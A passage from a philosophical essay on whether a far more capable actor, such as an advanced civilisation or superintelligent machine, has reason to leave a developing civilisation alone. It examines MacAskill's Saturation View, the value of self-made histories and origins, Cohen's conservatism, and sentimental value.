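Suppose the actor's own people already have ten units in one region, and a developing civilisation has one unit in another. The actor could clear that civilisation's planet and settle more of its own people there. However many it settled, they would add less than 0.00005 in value, while the galaxy would lose 0.63. The actor therefore has a strong reason to leave the planet alone.

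The result changes if the civilisation has independently come to live much as the actor's people do. Its one unit then adds only 0.00003, and almost any unfamiliar population would be a better use of the planet. If Conway Morris is right that evolution repeatedly produces similar minds, the theory might assign this little value to many civilisations, merely because they resemble one they have never met.

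The theory favours replacing even an unfamiliar civilisation if the actor can think of a better use for its resources. If the planet's resources could support one unit of well-being in each of three empty regions, replacing its inhabitants would raise the value from 0.63 to about 1.90. If the actor instead replaced them with a manufactured population that had exactly the same experiences, the value would not change. Forethought states this as a principle, *Fixed-Type Anonymity*, on which two worlds with the same distribution of types and well-being are equally good. An experience's type does not depend on who produced it, so the substitution objection applies in full. However, the theory only ranks outcomes, so an actor that accepted it could still believe that killing the inhabitants would violate their rights.

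The theory also gives no general reason to withhold help. Making a planet's people happier without changing the character of their experiences would always be an improvement. But contact that made two civilisations alike could reduce total value, even if both benefited. Two civilisations with five units of well-being each, in separate regions, have a combined value of 1.99. If contact doubled everyone's well-being but moved both civilisations into one region, the total would fall to about 1.00.

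How much the theory protects separate cultures also depends on whether it counts experiences or whole lives. MacAskill prefers to count experiences. If it counted lives, he points out, the theory would give priority to helping "weirdos" over "normies", even when the normies were worse off and would gain more. But counting experiences creates a different problem, as an example from Livermore shows. Three people each have three experiences. In one world, everyone has X, then Y, then Z. In another, the three lives all differ, but each experience still occurs three times overall. Counted by experience, the two worlds are equally varied. So, by this count, nothing would be lost if an actor merged a thousand cultures into one where everyone lived the same very long life, as long as that life included the experiences of all thousand.

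### Soft saturation

In the illustration, a region is nearly full after a few units. MacAskill's default, which he calls *soft saturation*, is much gentler. Value rises almost in proportion to well-being until the number of very similar experiences becomes huge. This could be because a region has a great deal of room, so that filling half of it takes, in one of his examples, trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. The curve itself could also stay nearly straight for longer, as it does with

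φ(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*)

When *k* is 10, the curve differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 at half its maximum. MacAskill writes in his replies to readers, also titled *The Saturation View*, that an exact copy of a happy life adds almost as much value as the first.

According to Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View*, the theory behaves just like the total view at small scales, provided the experiences are diverse, so it is much less distinctive for a planet of a few billion people. An unfamiliar civilisation of that size would be worth hardly more than an equally happy population of the actor's own kind, and the reason not to replace it with such a population almost disappears. The reason to replace a familiar civilisation with a novel one also weakens. The remaining consideration is the total amount of well-being, and a capable actor could probably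 fit more of it onto a planet than the inhabitants do.

The theory again gives distinctive results for an actor that works on a large enough scale. At the earlier estimate of 10^17 simulated lives a second, one planet-sized computer would need about 300 billion years to make 10^36 copies of a single life, but a billion such computers would need only about 300 years. An actor that had spent centuries filling its galaxy with copies of its favourite life might find that more copies added little value, and that a planet of strangers was worth far more.

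### Suffering of a familiar kind

If additional happiness of the same kind adds less and less value, additional suffering of the same kind might also matter less and less, with disturbing results. In the illustration, suppose the universe already contains ten units of one kind of suffering. Any further amount of that kind, however large, makes the world worse by less than 0.00005. Giving one person 0.001 units of a pleasure unlike any that already exists makes it better by about 0.001. Inflicting that kind of suffering on a billion people through torture, while giving someone else the small pleasure, would therefore count as an improvement. An actor that accepted this theory would also have little reason to relieve a famine if enough similar famines had already happened elsewhere.

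Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and MacAskill considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. The obvious fix is to let suffering add up without limit while keeping happiness bounded. But then even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of good, and an actor would have to devote itself entirely to preventing that suffering.

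MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get faces much the same problem when combined with the usual rule for decisions under uncertainty, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Suppose an actor thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. It can do something that creates one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the actor should go ahead under this rule. He concludes that everyone has to either accept that additional suffering can count for very little, give up the usual rule, or let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate every choice.

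This is a fair point about rival theories, but it remains just as hard to believe that extra suffering matters less when many similar beings already suffer. MacAskill adds that soft saturation, together with an enormously high limit on how bad things can get, would confine the problem to cases with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers. That is reassuring about human decisions, but less so about a capable actor, which might be able to create that many.

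Some readers had a different complaint, that a thousand kinds of torture are surely no worse than the same amount of one kind. MacAskill weakly feels that the varied tortures are worse, but he answers the complaint with a version of the theory that has many types of good experience and only one type of bad. But if additional suffering still added less and less badness, every kind of suffering would make every other kind count for less. Livermore's proposal to treat suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare seems more sensible, although without a limit on badness it leaves the problem of tiny probabilities unsolved.

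### Worth that depends on strangers

On the Saturation View, the value of a planet's happiness depends on whether similar beings have been happy elsewhere, perhaps in a galaxy its inhabitants will never see. Philosophers call a theory *separable* if people unaffected by a choice can never change which option is better. The Saturation View is not separable, and no theory that ranks Variety above Homogeneity could be, because a life is unusual only in comparison with other lives.

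A collaborator of MacAskill's has raised this kind of objection to a different theory. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) criticises the proposal to add together the average well-being of each generation. On that proposal, an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider how well people were living in Egypt, across an ocean that nobody could cross. The paper argues that this is as implausible as making a decision today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and it applies the same objection to aliens too distant to contact. It allows that other people's lives can be relevant when there is a significant relationship with them, such as trade or membership of the same political community.

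The Saturation View in effect makes similarity a relationship of this kind. Forethought defends it by arguing that the dependence is narrow. If two populations occupy separate parts of the map, their values add together, so the Egyptians make no difference to people unlike them. And if somebody had already made trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, it would seem natural to create something new instead of another replica. This is persuasive about which people to create, but much less so about people who already exist, because an actor that discovers a second planet like theirs has learned nothing about them that makes their deaths matter less.

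The dependence also becomes stronger in a crowded universe. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved that a large enough population of unaffected people makes many non-separable theories based only on people's levels of well-being agree with theories that add up each person's contribution. Their proofs do not cover the Saturation View, which also depends on types, but something similar happens in the illustration. A small addition to a region that already has *x* units is worth about e^(−*x*) times its well-being. An actor making small changes would in practice be adding up well-being, with a weight for each kind of experience determined by distant strangers. It could not observe most of those strangers, so it would have to guess how much the planet in front of it was worth.

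If the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every possible kind of experience has presumably occurred infinitely often. Every region would then be full, so saving a planet would add nothing. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. On that measure, saving the planet would make the universe better, but only by an infinitely small amount.

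### Whether Variety really is better

Several readers told MacAskill that Homogeneity seemed to them the better world. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's life better. The same objection applies to the earlier example of contact, where everyone became twice as well off but the result counted as a loss under the theory.

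MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about whether each person in Variety is better off. He argues that if a strict Pareto principle rules out such claims, it also rules out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people's well-being. He also asks doubters to imagine an extremely long life that they could fill either with many wonderful experiences or with the single best moment repeated for ever. He expects many people to choose the variety, even if they could never get bored. Utilitarians often hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, and if so, what is good within one life should also be good across many.

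That comparison is weakest where Thornley's objection is strongest, because someone who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in a galaxy. A capable actor that watched every planet might enjoy the variety, but its enjoyment would be ordinary well-being, which Thornley can count too. MacAskill says "Totally fair" to people who remain unmoved, and asks them to consider the theory's other advantages. One is that its upper limit on value stops small chances of enormous gains from dominating decisions. In the nine-square version, a guaranteed world worth 6 is better than any gamble that has less than a two-thirds chance of success and yields nothing otherwise.

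Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* accepts that the varied world is better but rejects MacAskill's explanation. It holds that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, as John Stuart Mill argued, so no theorist can list those lives in advance, and that the variety that matters is a by-product of people developing freely. This is a serious difficulty for a capable actor, whose list might omit the best thing on an unfamiliar planet. MacAskill worries instead that people who each freely pursue the best life may all settle on the same one, so that preserving variety would take coordination. If the Cosmos Institute is right, an unfamiliar planet would not need an outsider to make it more varied. A manufactured population with all the same experiences as a free one would also lack something of value, because its members would not have worked out for themselves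 how to live.

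## Whether it matters that a civilisation made itself

Two populations could have exactly the same experiences but different pasts. One might have developed its laws and music over thousands of years, while a capable actor assembled the other last week and gave its people memories of a history that never happened. If the first population is worth more because of how it came about, the actor has a reason to preserve it, even if it could copy it perfectly.

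### Napoleon's hat

About 25 of Napoleon's two-cornered hats survive, and Baum and Owe mention that Sotheby's auctioned one for $1.4 million. A hat from the same workshop that Napoleon never wore would fetch much less, even if no test could tell the two apart. His hat is special because of its history, so its special value can't be intrinsic.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that such a hat can still be valuable for its own sake, and not only as a means of feeling connected to Napoleon. Discussing a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, they grant that a wish for connection may explain why people came to value it, but deny that this makes its value instrumental. An untouched wilderness is a clearer example, because people can value one that nobody will ever be able to visit. People could value a civilisation in a distant galaxy in the same way.

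Another objection is that the valuable thing is the fact that a hat Napoleon wore exists, rather than the hat itself. Napoleon is part of that fact, so its value would be intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the hat's existence matters only because the hat does. They add that people can think Diana's dress worth preserving without thinking that it makes the world better.

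This dispute affects what a capable actor should do. If only valuable facts count, the actor should bring about as many of them as it can, and could make up for one lost civilisation by creating two. But if some valuable things should mainly be protected, creating more of them does not excuse destroying one.

However, Napoleon's hat is an imperfect model for a civilisation, because its importance comes from its owner. A civilisation that made itself has no famous owner, so its defenders need another reason to care about its past.

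### Losing one culture among many

Neil Levy imagines an assimilation machine that painlessly turns members of a minority into members of the dominant culture, but only if they agree to it. According to Baum and Owe, his examples include Inuit and Aboriginal Australians who become English-speaking Western liberals and may be better off because they gain the majority's advantages. The minority's culture disappears, although nobody dies.

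This still seems a loss, and Levy explains why by ruling out two other reasons for regret. The former members may have benefited, so people don't regret it on their behalf. The reduction in variety is too small to explain so much regret. Levy concludes that people must also value the particular culture.

Elliott Sober reasoned the same way about species. A defender of variety could reply that if people treat each species as a small loss, they will ignore one extinction after another until hardly any species remain. *The Value of Biodiversity*, a set of course notes on Sober's essay, answers that a slippery slope argument does not show how close disaster is. The reply may justify a general policy against extinctions, but it does not explain why someone would grieve over a single beetle. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, also separates the two values.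 If a species dies out in one valley but survives in the next, the first valley has lost variety although no species has gone extinct.

Levy's elimination is incomplete. A very unusual culture might add a great deal to variety even among thousands of others. His examples also have a painful history. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century to assimilate them, and readers who know this may find it hard to imagine a machine that everyone enters freely. A better test would use a fictional culture that closely resembles its neighbours and has never been harmed by them. Many people would probably still feel some regret, though perhaps less.

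Sober did not conclude that natural origin is what matters. An Oxford University Press summary of his essay lists ranking the wild above the domesticated among the arguments he found lacking. *Cultural diversity and biodiversity* (Heyd, 2010) describes his alternative, which compares species to works of art because people value both for being unique and want to keep them in their proper setting. But people also seem to care more about the origins of art than about the origins of anything else.

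### Restored landscapes and forged paintings

Elliot, in *Faking Nature*, a 1982 essay, begins with a company that wants to dig up sand dunes for rutile, an ore of titanium, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. Real restorations tend to be poor, but he supposes that this one is perfect. The company argues that any loss of value will therefore be temporary. His argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

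1. Part of the value of a wild place depends on its origin, because people have not shaped it and an unbroken chain of natural causes connects it to its distant past.
2. A perfect restoration has a different origin, because people contrived it and the mine broke the chain.
3. Even a perfect restoration therefore lacks part of the value of the place it replaced.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, so the examples mostly support premise 1. In one, an engineer who has to lay a sewer through a garden offers to replace a fragile sculpture with a replica that no expert could distinguish from it. The owner might prefer the replica to nothing but would hardly call it full compensation. In another, someone is delighted with a Vermeer they got for their birthday, until they learn it is an exact copy of one that no longer exists. The last example shows that an origin can also lower a thing's value. A person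 treasures a delicate bone carving and then discovers that somebody committed murder to get the bone.

On this view, the loss is real even if nobody notices it. If a thief secretly swaps a Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner has still lost something. Similarly, an actor that dismantled a planet overnight and rebuilt it exactly by morning, people included, would have destroyed something valuable.

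Elliot accepts that other considerations can outweigh this value, that disease is natural and still bad, and that turning barren land into something richer may be an improvement. He also recommends that environmentalists argue first that restorations fail in practice, because that argument persuades people with very different values. It would not apply to an actor whose restorations were perfect.

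The comparison with art is imperfect because people judge a painting partly by what the artist was trying to do, and a dune has no artist. In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light rejects the analogy with forgery and distinguishes restorations offered as an excuse for doing damage from those that only repair existing damage. If a supernova had sterilised a planet and an actor rebuilt its civilisation from old records, the result might lack some of the original's value, but the actor would have done nothing wrong by trying.

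Civilisations suit the comparison with art better than dunes do, because their laws and songs have authors, even if there are thousands of them and nobody remembers their names.

### What went into making a thing

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the value of origins differently in *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia. He distinguished things people want more of, such as knowledge, from things they regard as sacred or, in secular terms, inviolable. People may see no need for more of the second kind but still think it terrible to destroy one that exists. For example, few would want scientists to engineer extra bird species, but many would be ashamed if humans wiped out an existing one.

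Dworkin traced this attitude to the process that created the thing. He argued that works of art embody human creative effort, while species embody a natural process of creation that can take millions of years. Deliberately destroying such a thing wastes what went into it, so people have a reason not to destroy it even if nobody has any use for it. A civilisation embodies both kinds of creation, because evolution produced its people and they produced nearly everything else.

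This argument directly answers the substitution objection, because an actor that destroys one civilisation and makes a million others has still wasted everything that went into the first. On this argument, the actor also need not fill the galaxy with new civilisations, as it might have to if having more of them were simply better.

But Dworkin was describing convictions he thought many people share, not trying to prove them. Heyd objects that an achievement takes intentional effort, whereas "in nature things just happen", so there is nobody to respect for the result. He also notes that people feel no such shame about losing bacteria or rats. These objections are much stronger when applied to species than to civilisations, whose members made many deliberate efforts. Heyd accepts that respect for past human effort may justify protecting cultures.

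Even if Dworkin's argument succeeds, it gives outsiders a reason not to destroy a civilisation but little reason to stay away from it. Curing a civilisation's diseases would waste nothing that had been invested in it. A civilisation that outsiders had taught and governed for centuries would deserve protection too, because its history would also contain a great deal of creative effort.

### Achievements and gifts

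Someone who reaches a summit by helicopter sees the same view as the climbers but has not climbed the mountain. The philosopher Gwen Bradford developed an account of what is missing in *Achievement* (2015). Applied to a civilisation that receives help, the argument runs as follows:

1. An achievement consists of a difficult process and its product. The achiever must also bring the product about competently, so a lucky accident does not count.
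2. Much of an achievement's value lies in the process, which demands an intense use of will and reason.
3. People who receive a finished result from an outsider have not gone through that process.
4. They therefore gain the product without the achievement.

If a capable actor sent a planet the proof of a famous theorem, the planet's mathematicians could learn from it, but none of them would have proved the theorem. Understanding the proof might take hard work and could also be an achievement, though a different one.

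How much the loss matters depends on the product. The view from the top is usually a small part of why people climb a mountain. But nearly all the value of finding a cure for a fatal childhood disease lies in the cure itself, and few parents would forgive an actor that withheld it so that local doctors could find it themselves. Gifts can also free people for other difficult work, such as writing novels in the time they once spent carrying water from a well.

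The value of achievement gives a more capable civilisation a good reason not to hand over every answer to another, but a weak reason not to replace it. If the more capable civilisation only wanted the universe to contain many achievements, it could replace a planet's inhabitants with a larger population that struggled just as hard. Anyone who objects to this must care about the people already there, or about what they have made.

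### Keeping what already exists

Something can have historical value without being irreplaceable. Matthes argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that historically significant objects give people a connection with the past they could not otherwise have, and that the objects keep this value even when a suitable replacement exists. One fragment of Roman pottery may provide that connection about as well as another. An actor that valued self-made civilisations in general could likewise accept the loss of one if another took its place.

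The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a reason to care about the particular thing. He describes "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", which applies even when the replacement would be more valuable. His main argument has roughly this form:

1. Some things that already exist are valuable.
2. A person can reasonably value such a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it.
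3. Valuing it in this way includes having a reason to keep it, even if something better could replace it.
4. There is therefore some reason not to trade existing valuable things for better ones.

Townspeople might agree that a new church would be slightly more beautiful than their medieval one and still refuse to knock the old one down. Someone who would always make the exchange seems to value beauty in general but not any particular beautiful thing.

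Cohen also considers how people value some things because of a special relation to them, such as a sentimental attachment. He then considers the idea that not everything should be open to redesign, because people must accept some things as given. A capable actor could redesign almost anything, so it would have to choose to treat another civilisation as given.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains the essay, describes the bias as "non-absolute". In an earlier version of the essay, Cohen declined to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagrees with that refusal. The weight matters a great deal here because a small bias would protect a planet from a replacement that was one per cent better, but not from one that was ten times better,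 which a capable actor might be able to make.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies the bias. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can explain many of Cohen's examples without it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that they can count historical significance as a source of final value. The medieval church would then be worth more than its beauty, and replacing it might not be an improvement. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, sees problems both with the view that existing things deserve special protection because they exist and with the view that the bias comes from the proper way to value things. Nebel prefers "object-affecting" conservatism, which focuses on what a thing loses when it is destroyed. Failing to make a replacement causes no such loss, because the replacement never exists.

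Whatever its justification, this bias can conflict with restraint. Independent civilisations often destroy valuable things of their own. They pull down old districts, and their languages die out when children prefer to speak another. An actor that wanted to keep everything valuable would have to stop them, which would turn the planet into a museum. Heyd makes a related point about cultural reservations, which preserve a record of a way of life that people no longer live. People who value a civilisation's self-made history have to accept that the civilisation will destroy some of it.

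### Five test cases

The arguments agree about a civilisation that made itself entirely and come apart when outsiders have had some part in its history. Suppose an actor comes across five civilisations:

- The first is untouched, and no outsider has ever affected it.
- The second is an atom-for-atom copy of the first, which another actor finished this morning.
- The third is a simulation. Its maker chose the laws and starting conditions, and has not interfered during the ten thousand years of history inside it. Its inhabitants are conscious.
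- Outsiders seeded the fourth by putting living cells on a barren planet three billion years ago. They never came back.
- Outsiders helped the fifth once, in secret, by ending a plague five centuries ago. Its people believe that their own doctors did it.

| Civilisation | Self-made by Elliot's standard of origin? | Self-made by Dworkin's standard of creative effort? | Self-made by Bradford's standard of achievement? |
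|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from lucky accidents |
| Copy | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| Simulation | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Seeded | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Helped once | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes, apart from ending the plague |

None of these philosophers discussed the five cases, so the answers here extend their views. The copy does worst of the five. A composer in it may remember writing a symphony, but someone else wrote it, since she has existed only since this morning. She can still write another. In a thousand years the copy will have a substantial history of its own, and both creative effort and achievement will count in its favour.

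The three accounts disagree about whether the simulated civilisation made itself. By Elliot's standard, it looks like an artefact, because its maker chose everything from the physics upwards, even though an unbroken chain of causes runs through its history. By the other two standards, it made itself, because they concern what its people did, and its people did as much as people on a planet would have done. If that is right, an actor can create self-made civilisations by starting a simulation and leaving it alone. The value of self-making would not stop such an actor from creating substitutes, but it would also be a reason for restraint towards them.

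The seeded planet resembles a stand of mountain ash that Elliot had long admired for its tall, straight, evenly spaced trees. He valued it less after learning that somebody had planted it to replace a forest lost to fire. But the planters chose the species, and their choices still showed in the spacing. After three billion years of evolution, the seeders' choices would show far less in the inhabitants' laws or music.

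Cohen's argument does not use the idea of self-making. It gives some protection to all five civilisations, including the copy, provided they are valuable. Once both the original and the copy exist, the actor has a reason to keep both.

### Whether origins are relevant

The case against origin affecting value is strongest for individual people. A child conceived through IVF is worth as much as any other child. If one inhabited planet were an atom-for-atom copy of another, the lives on both would matter equally, and letting two copied people die to save one original would give origin far too much weight. So if a civilisation's origin adds value, it adds it to what its people have made together, not to the people themselves.

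Even there, the comparison with a Vermeer may mislead. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1968 that particular works can be forged in some arts, such as painting, but not in others, such as literature, where an accurate new printing of a novel is a genuine copy. Much of a civilisation is like the novel. Its songs, recipes, laws and theorems survive copying and are still the work of their original authors. A copy would lack original manuscripts, old buildings and a past of its own, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than the loss of a culture.

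One can also ask why a thing's history should affect its value when many other relations, such as a planet's distance from a certain star, do not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features that make a thing valuable from what makes those features count. A hat's history may give it value, even if the history counts only because people have certain attitudes to it. If a civilisation's history counts only in this way, the argument gives a reason only to actors that already care about history, as with Veit's objection to variety.

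### Borrowed and terrible histories

No society on Earth has made itself without outside influence. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The cultural conversation of mankind*, ancient Greece took its alphabet from the Phoenicians, its astronomy from Babylon and the idea of money from Lydia. Around 280 BC a Babylonian priest founded a school of astronomy on the island of Kos. If a civilisation had to be isolated to count as self-made, the Greeks would not count, and the value of being self-made would belong at best to whole planets.

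The Greeks reworked what they borrowed. The Phoenician alphabet had no letters for vowels, so they turned some of its spare consonants into vowels and used the new alphabet to write down Homer. Greek culture seems self-made enough for most purposes, because Greeks decided what to take and what to do with it. A far more capable civilisation could in principle be the kind of neighbour the Phoenicians were. The danger is that its gifts might be too useful to refuse and too far beyond the recipients' understanding to rework.

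People have organised slavery and massacres without help from outsiders, and a massacre can be both difficult and competently carried out. If self-making always added value, it would add some to these as well, which is hard to believe.

A better view is that self-making adds value only to things that are already good in some other way. *A Distinction in Value* discusses a similar dependence in Christine Korsgaard's example of a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. Similarly, people may value a legal system partly because their ancestors worked it out themselves, but only if it is reasonably just. On this view, an actor that freed a planet's slaves would destroy nothing of value in slavery itself. It might deprive the planet's people of the later achievement of abolishing slavery themselves, but that is a very weak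 reason to leave anyone enslaved for another century.

### How much help a self-made history allows

Ending one plague changes who survives, who meets whom and which children they have. After enough generations, probably everyone on the planet would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If a civilisation stops being self-made whenever an outsider greatly changes its history, then this one stopped being self-made with the secret cure. But a storm or a comet could have changed its history just as much, and nobody would say that the survivors' poems were therefore not their own.

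It seems more sensible to ask who directed the civilisation's development. The outsiders who ended the plague did not choose what the survivors would believe, build or write. The civilisation did not develop independently in the strict sense, because outsiders changed its history, but it still made itself. The value of a self-made history therefore supports a weaker rule than complete restraint, one that allows interventions that don't direct a civilisation's development.

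Steering comes in degrees, and its effects may fade. A set of teaching notes, *Robert Elliot, “Faking Nature”*, raises the question of whether human influence on a landscape "washes out" over time. For a civilisation, the answer probably depends on whether later generations can revise what they received. An outsider's advice on irrigation may leave no trace after a few centuries of local improvements, but a religion that outsiders designed to discourage all questions could last indefinitely. Small gifts can also add up, and a people that received an answer every time it got stuck might never develop its own way of looking for one.

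Protection is the easiest kind of help to justify. Elliot considers the objection that a national park is artificial because people preserve it with laws and boundaries. He answers that what remains inside is still genuine, because preventing damage is different from repairing it. The threat may even be natural, since one of his examples is defending the Great Barrier Reef against a coral-eating starfish. By the same reasoning, an actor could deflect an asteroid without making a planet's history any less its inhabitants' own. If it acted only after the impact, it could restore the civilisation, but there would still be a break in that civilisation's history.

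Improving people's bodies or minds is harder to judge. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancement but conclude that it does not support a sweeping objection. It may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features. An actor that slowed the ageing of a planet's poets would arguably be conserving something, but one that rewrote their personalities to make them more productive would be replacing them.

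Judged by origin and achievement, a civilisation loses most clearly when outsiders control it, because the outsiders' purposes replace the inhabitants' own. Secrecy makes this worse. If outsiders ended every war by secretly changing generals' minds, the planet's people would take pride in a talent for peace that they did not have.

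## Sentimental value and the value of embodied life

A family may keep a grandmother's broken watch that no museum would want. The watch's history matters to them because they loved the person who wore it. A capable actor could be similarly fond of a developing civilisation, and might leave it alone even if the actor cared nothing for variety or self-made histories in general.

### What gives a thing sentimental value

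Sentimental value is the final value that a thing has for someone because of its link to people, events or times they care about. Philosophers have written little about it, though a 2003 paper by Anthony Hatzimoysis discusses examples such as broken ivory combs and pebbles from the beach. He held that people value such things for their own sake, but he called this value "complete" rather than "final", because a pebble is hardly the ultimate point of anyone's activity. Fletcher replied in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* (2008) that "final" only means "not instrumental", so the word fits pebbles.

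*Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2009) defines a thing as having sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because someone owned, gave or used it within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or because it played a part in a significant experience. The feelings have to exist at the start, but the value can outlast them. For example, a café may still mean something to a couple who separated years ago.

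Fletcher gives two reasons to think that keepsakes are more than a means to pleasant memories. Someone with a treasured sweater would refuse to swap it for a slightly better source of pleasure. And if they gave it up for a great deal of pleasure, they could still reasonably regret losing it, which would make no sense if they had only exchanged some pleasure for more pleasure. Many people also keep things that remind them of a dead husband or wife, knowing that they would be less unhappy without them. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that the best-known examples of objects valued for their history, such as Princess Diana's dress, can have final value. Whoever is right, people do refuse to swap such things, and a capable actor might too.

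Refusing a replacement is an answer to the substitution objection. An identical watch from a shop never belonged to the grandmother, and an actor attached to one particular civilisation could not satisfy that attachment by making another. But Fletcher accepts that the owner of the sweater would give it up for enough of something else, and the actor would presumably give up the civilisation on similar terms.

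### Links between strangers

Sentimental value depends on a link to someone's own life, and an actor that has just discovered a planet has almost no such link to it.

The two civilisations might share ancestors, if the more capable one's forebears had seeded the planet or lost a colony there. Shared ancestry alone is probably a weak source of affection. Some people feel tenderness for relatives they have never met, but humans have invaded one another despite all being distant cousins.

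A superintelligent machine would have a closer link to the civilisation that built it, and might be as fond of its makers as people are of a childhood home. Fletcher's account makes this less likely, because he thinks a purely commercial relationship, such as one between an employer and an employee, cannot give rise to sentimental value. A machine that people built for work may never have had any other kind of relationship with them. In any case, this link would protect only the makers, and not the inhabitants of other planets the machine found.

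A younger civilisation might also remind the actor of its own past. Windsor argues in *Keepsakes* that a keepsake must have a material continuity with a person, event or place from its owner's past. On this account, a planet that merely resembles the actor's early history is not a keepsake, though it could make the actor nostalgic, as a film could.

Long observation is the only link that complete strangers can form. The Blog of the APA's *On Sentimental Value* (2025) points out that an old neighbourhood or daily routine can become deeply sentimental in retrospect, even if it evoked no feelings at the time. Similarly, a planet might become part of the life of an actor that had watched it for ten thousand years. Lovett and Riedener (2025), in *Touching the Good*, propose that a value becomes significant to someone when it is manifest in their life or their life is manifest in it. A planet's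 music would presumably be manifest in the life of an observer who had listened to it for centuries. Such an attachment takes time to grow, so it could explain why an observer continues to leave a planet alone, but not why it did so in the first place.

### What an attachment could justify

Where a link does exist, the actor's attachment might do any of four things:

- explain why the actor holds back
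- permit it to hold back when it could do more good by intervening
- require it to hold back
- give other actors a reason to hold back

Attachment could plausibly explain why a civilisation leaves others alone. The Blog of the APA describes a study that asked people which three things they would save from a burning house once everyone was safe. About a third of the answers were sentimental items, such as photos, gifts and heirlooms. But people also visit, phone and send money to those they are fond of, so attachment could equally explain why a civilisation visited others.

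Permission matters when intervention would do more good overall. Suppose the actor could replace a contented population with a slightly happier one. On a strictly impartial view, perhaps it should. But most people think a family may keep its old house even if selling it and giving the money away would do more good, and the actor could claim the same freedom. That freedom has limits. Fletcher repeats Joel Feinberg's example of someone so attached to an old shirt that they wear it in freezing winds. The wearer is the one who gets cold, but an actor that let a planet starve because it was fond of the old way of life there would be making others suffer for its fondness.

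It is harder to show that sentiment could require restraint. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, held that love gives the lover especially compelling reasons but "entails no special obligation to the beloved". Those are reasons to serve the beloved's good, which may mean helping rather than leaving them alone. An actor without such love would lack even these reasons. On Frankfurt's view, it would not be overlooking anything, since he thought nothing is important in itself, apart from what someone cares about.

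Fletcher suggests that people should not destroy or damage what has sentimental value for someone else, though they need not pay for its upkeep. If so, when one actor cherishes a planet, other actors have a reason not to dismantle it. This gives the planet's inhabitants little security, because the others owe this respect to the one who cherishes it, who might die or lose interest.

The inhabitants' own attachments are a better basis for restraint. The inhabitants care about graves, rivers, songs and home towns. Even an actor with no tie to the planet can understand this, and so has a reason not to flood the towns or move the graves. But people who love their home town would usually be glad if an outsider stopped it from burning down, so their attachments are a reason against particular kinds of damage, not against intervention in general.

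### Affection that interferes

Parents who love their children still decide what the children eat, where they go to school and when they go to bed. People who adore their dogs keep them on leads and often neuter them. In the late 1990s, a wealthy family paid researchers in Texas to try to clone their dog, Missy. A clone would share Missy's genes but none of her years with the family, so it is hard to see how it could be the animal they loved. Vladimir Nabokov was devoted to butterflies and killed thousands of them for his collections.

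A civilisation that valued others as a curator values old paintings may come closer to leaving them alone. The Lascaux cave in France closed to the public in 1963 because visitors' breath was damaging its prehistoric paintings. But those paintings are finished, and the same care would keep a living culture from changing.

Frankfurt's account of love helps explain why affection so often has this result. He defined love as concern for the existence and good of a particular thing, for its own sake, where nothing else could take its place. Someone who believes an act would benefit what they love already has a reason to do it. An actor that loved a planet would therefore always have a reason to cure its diseases and correct its mistakes.

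Affection gives a more capable civilisation a reason to leave another alone only if it wants the other to do well more than it wants to keep the other close or unchanged. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love* explains that Frankfurt distinguished love from possessiveness and emotional dependency. He also thought that love does not need a response, and that the beloved may never know of it.

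The actor would also have to defer to the inhabitants about what is good for them. Samuel Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025), which Thomas Nagel reviewed in the London Review of Books, describes friends as deferring to each other's understanding of their own needs and interests, whether or not they agree with it. Parents of small children cannot defer as much, so an actor that saw itself as a parent would interfere more than one that saw itself as a friend. Even a friend helps when asked, but inhabitants who have never heard of the actor cannot ask, so it would have to guess what they would want.

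### Attachment in a mind that can edit itself

A capable actor might be able to remove an emotional attachment easily, and one might expect it to do so on reflection. It knows that the planet it has watched for centuries is no more valuable than many others, and that it would have grown fond of a different planet if it had gone there first. If its fondness is a bias, a mind that corrects its other errors should correct this one too.

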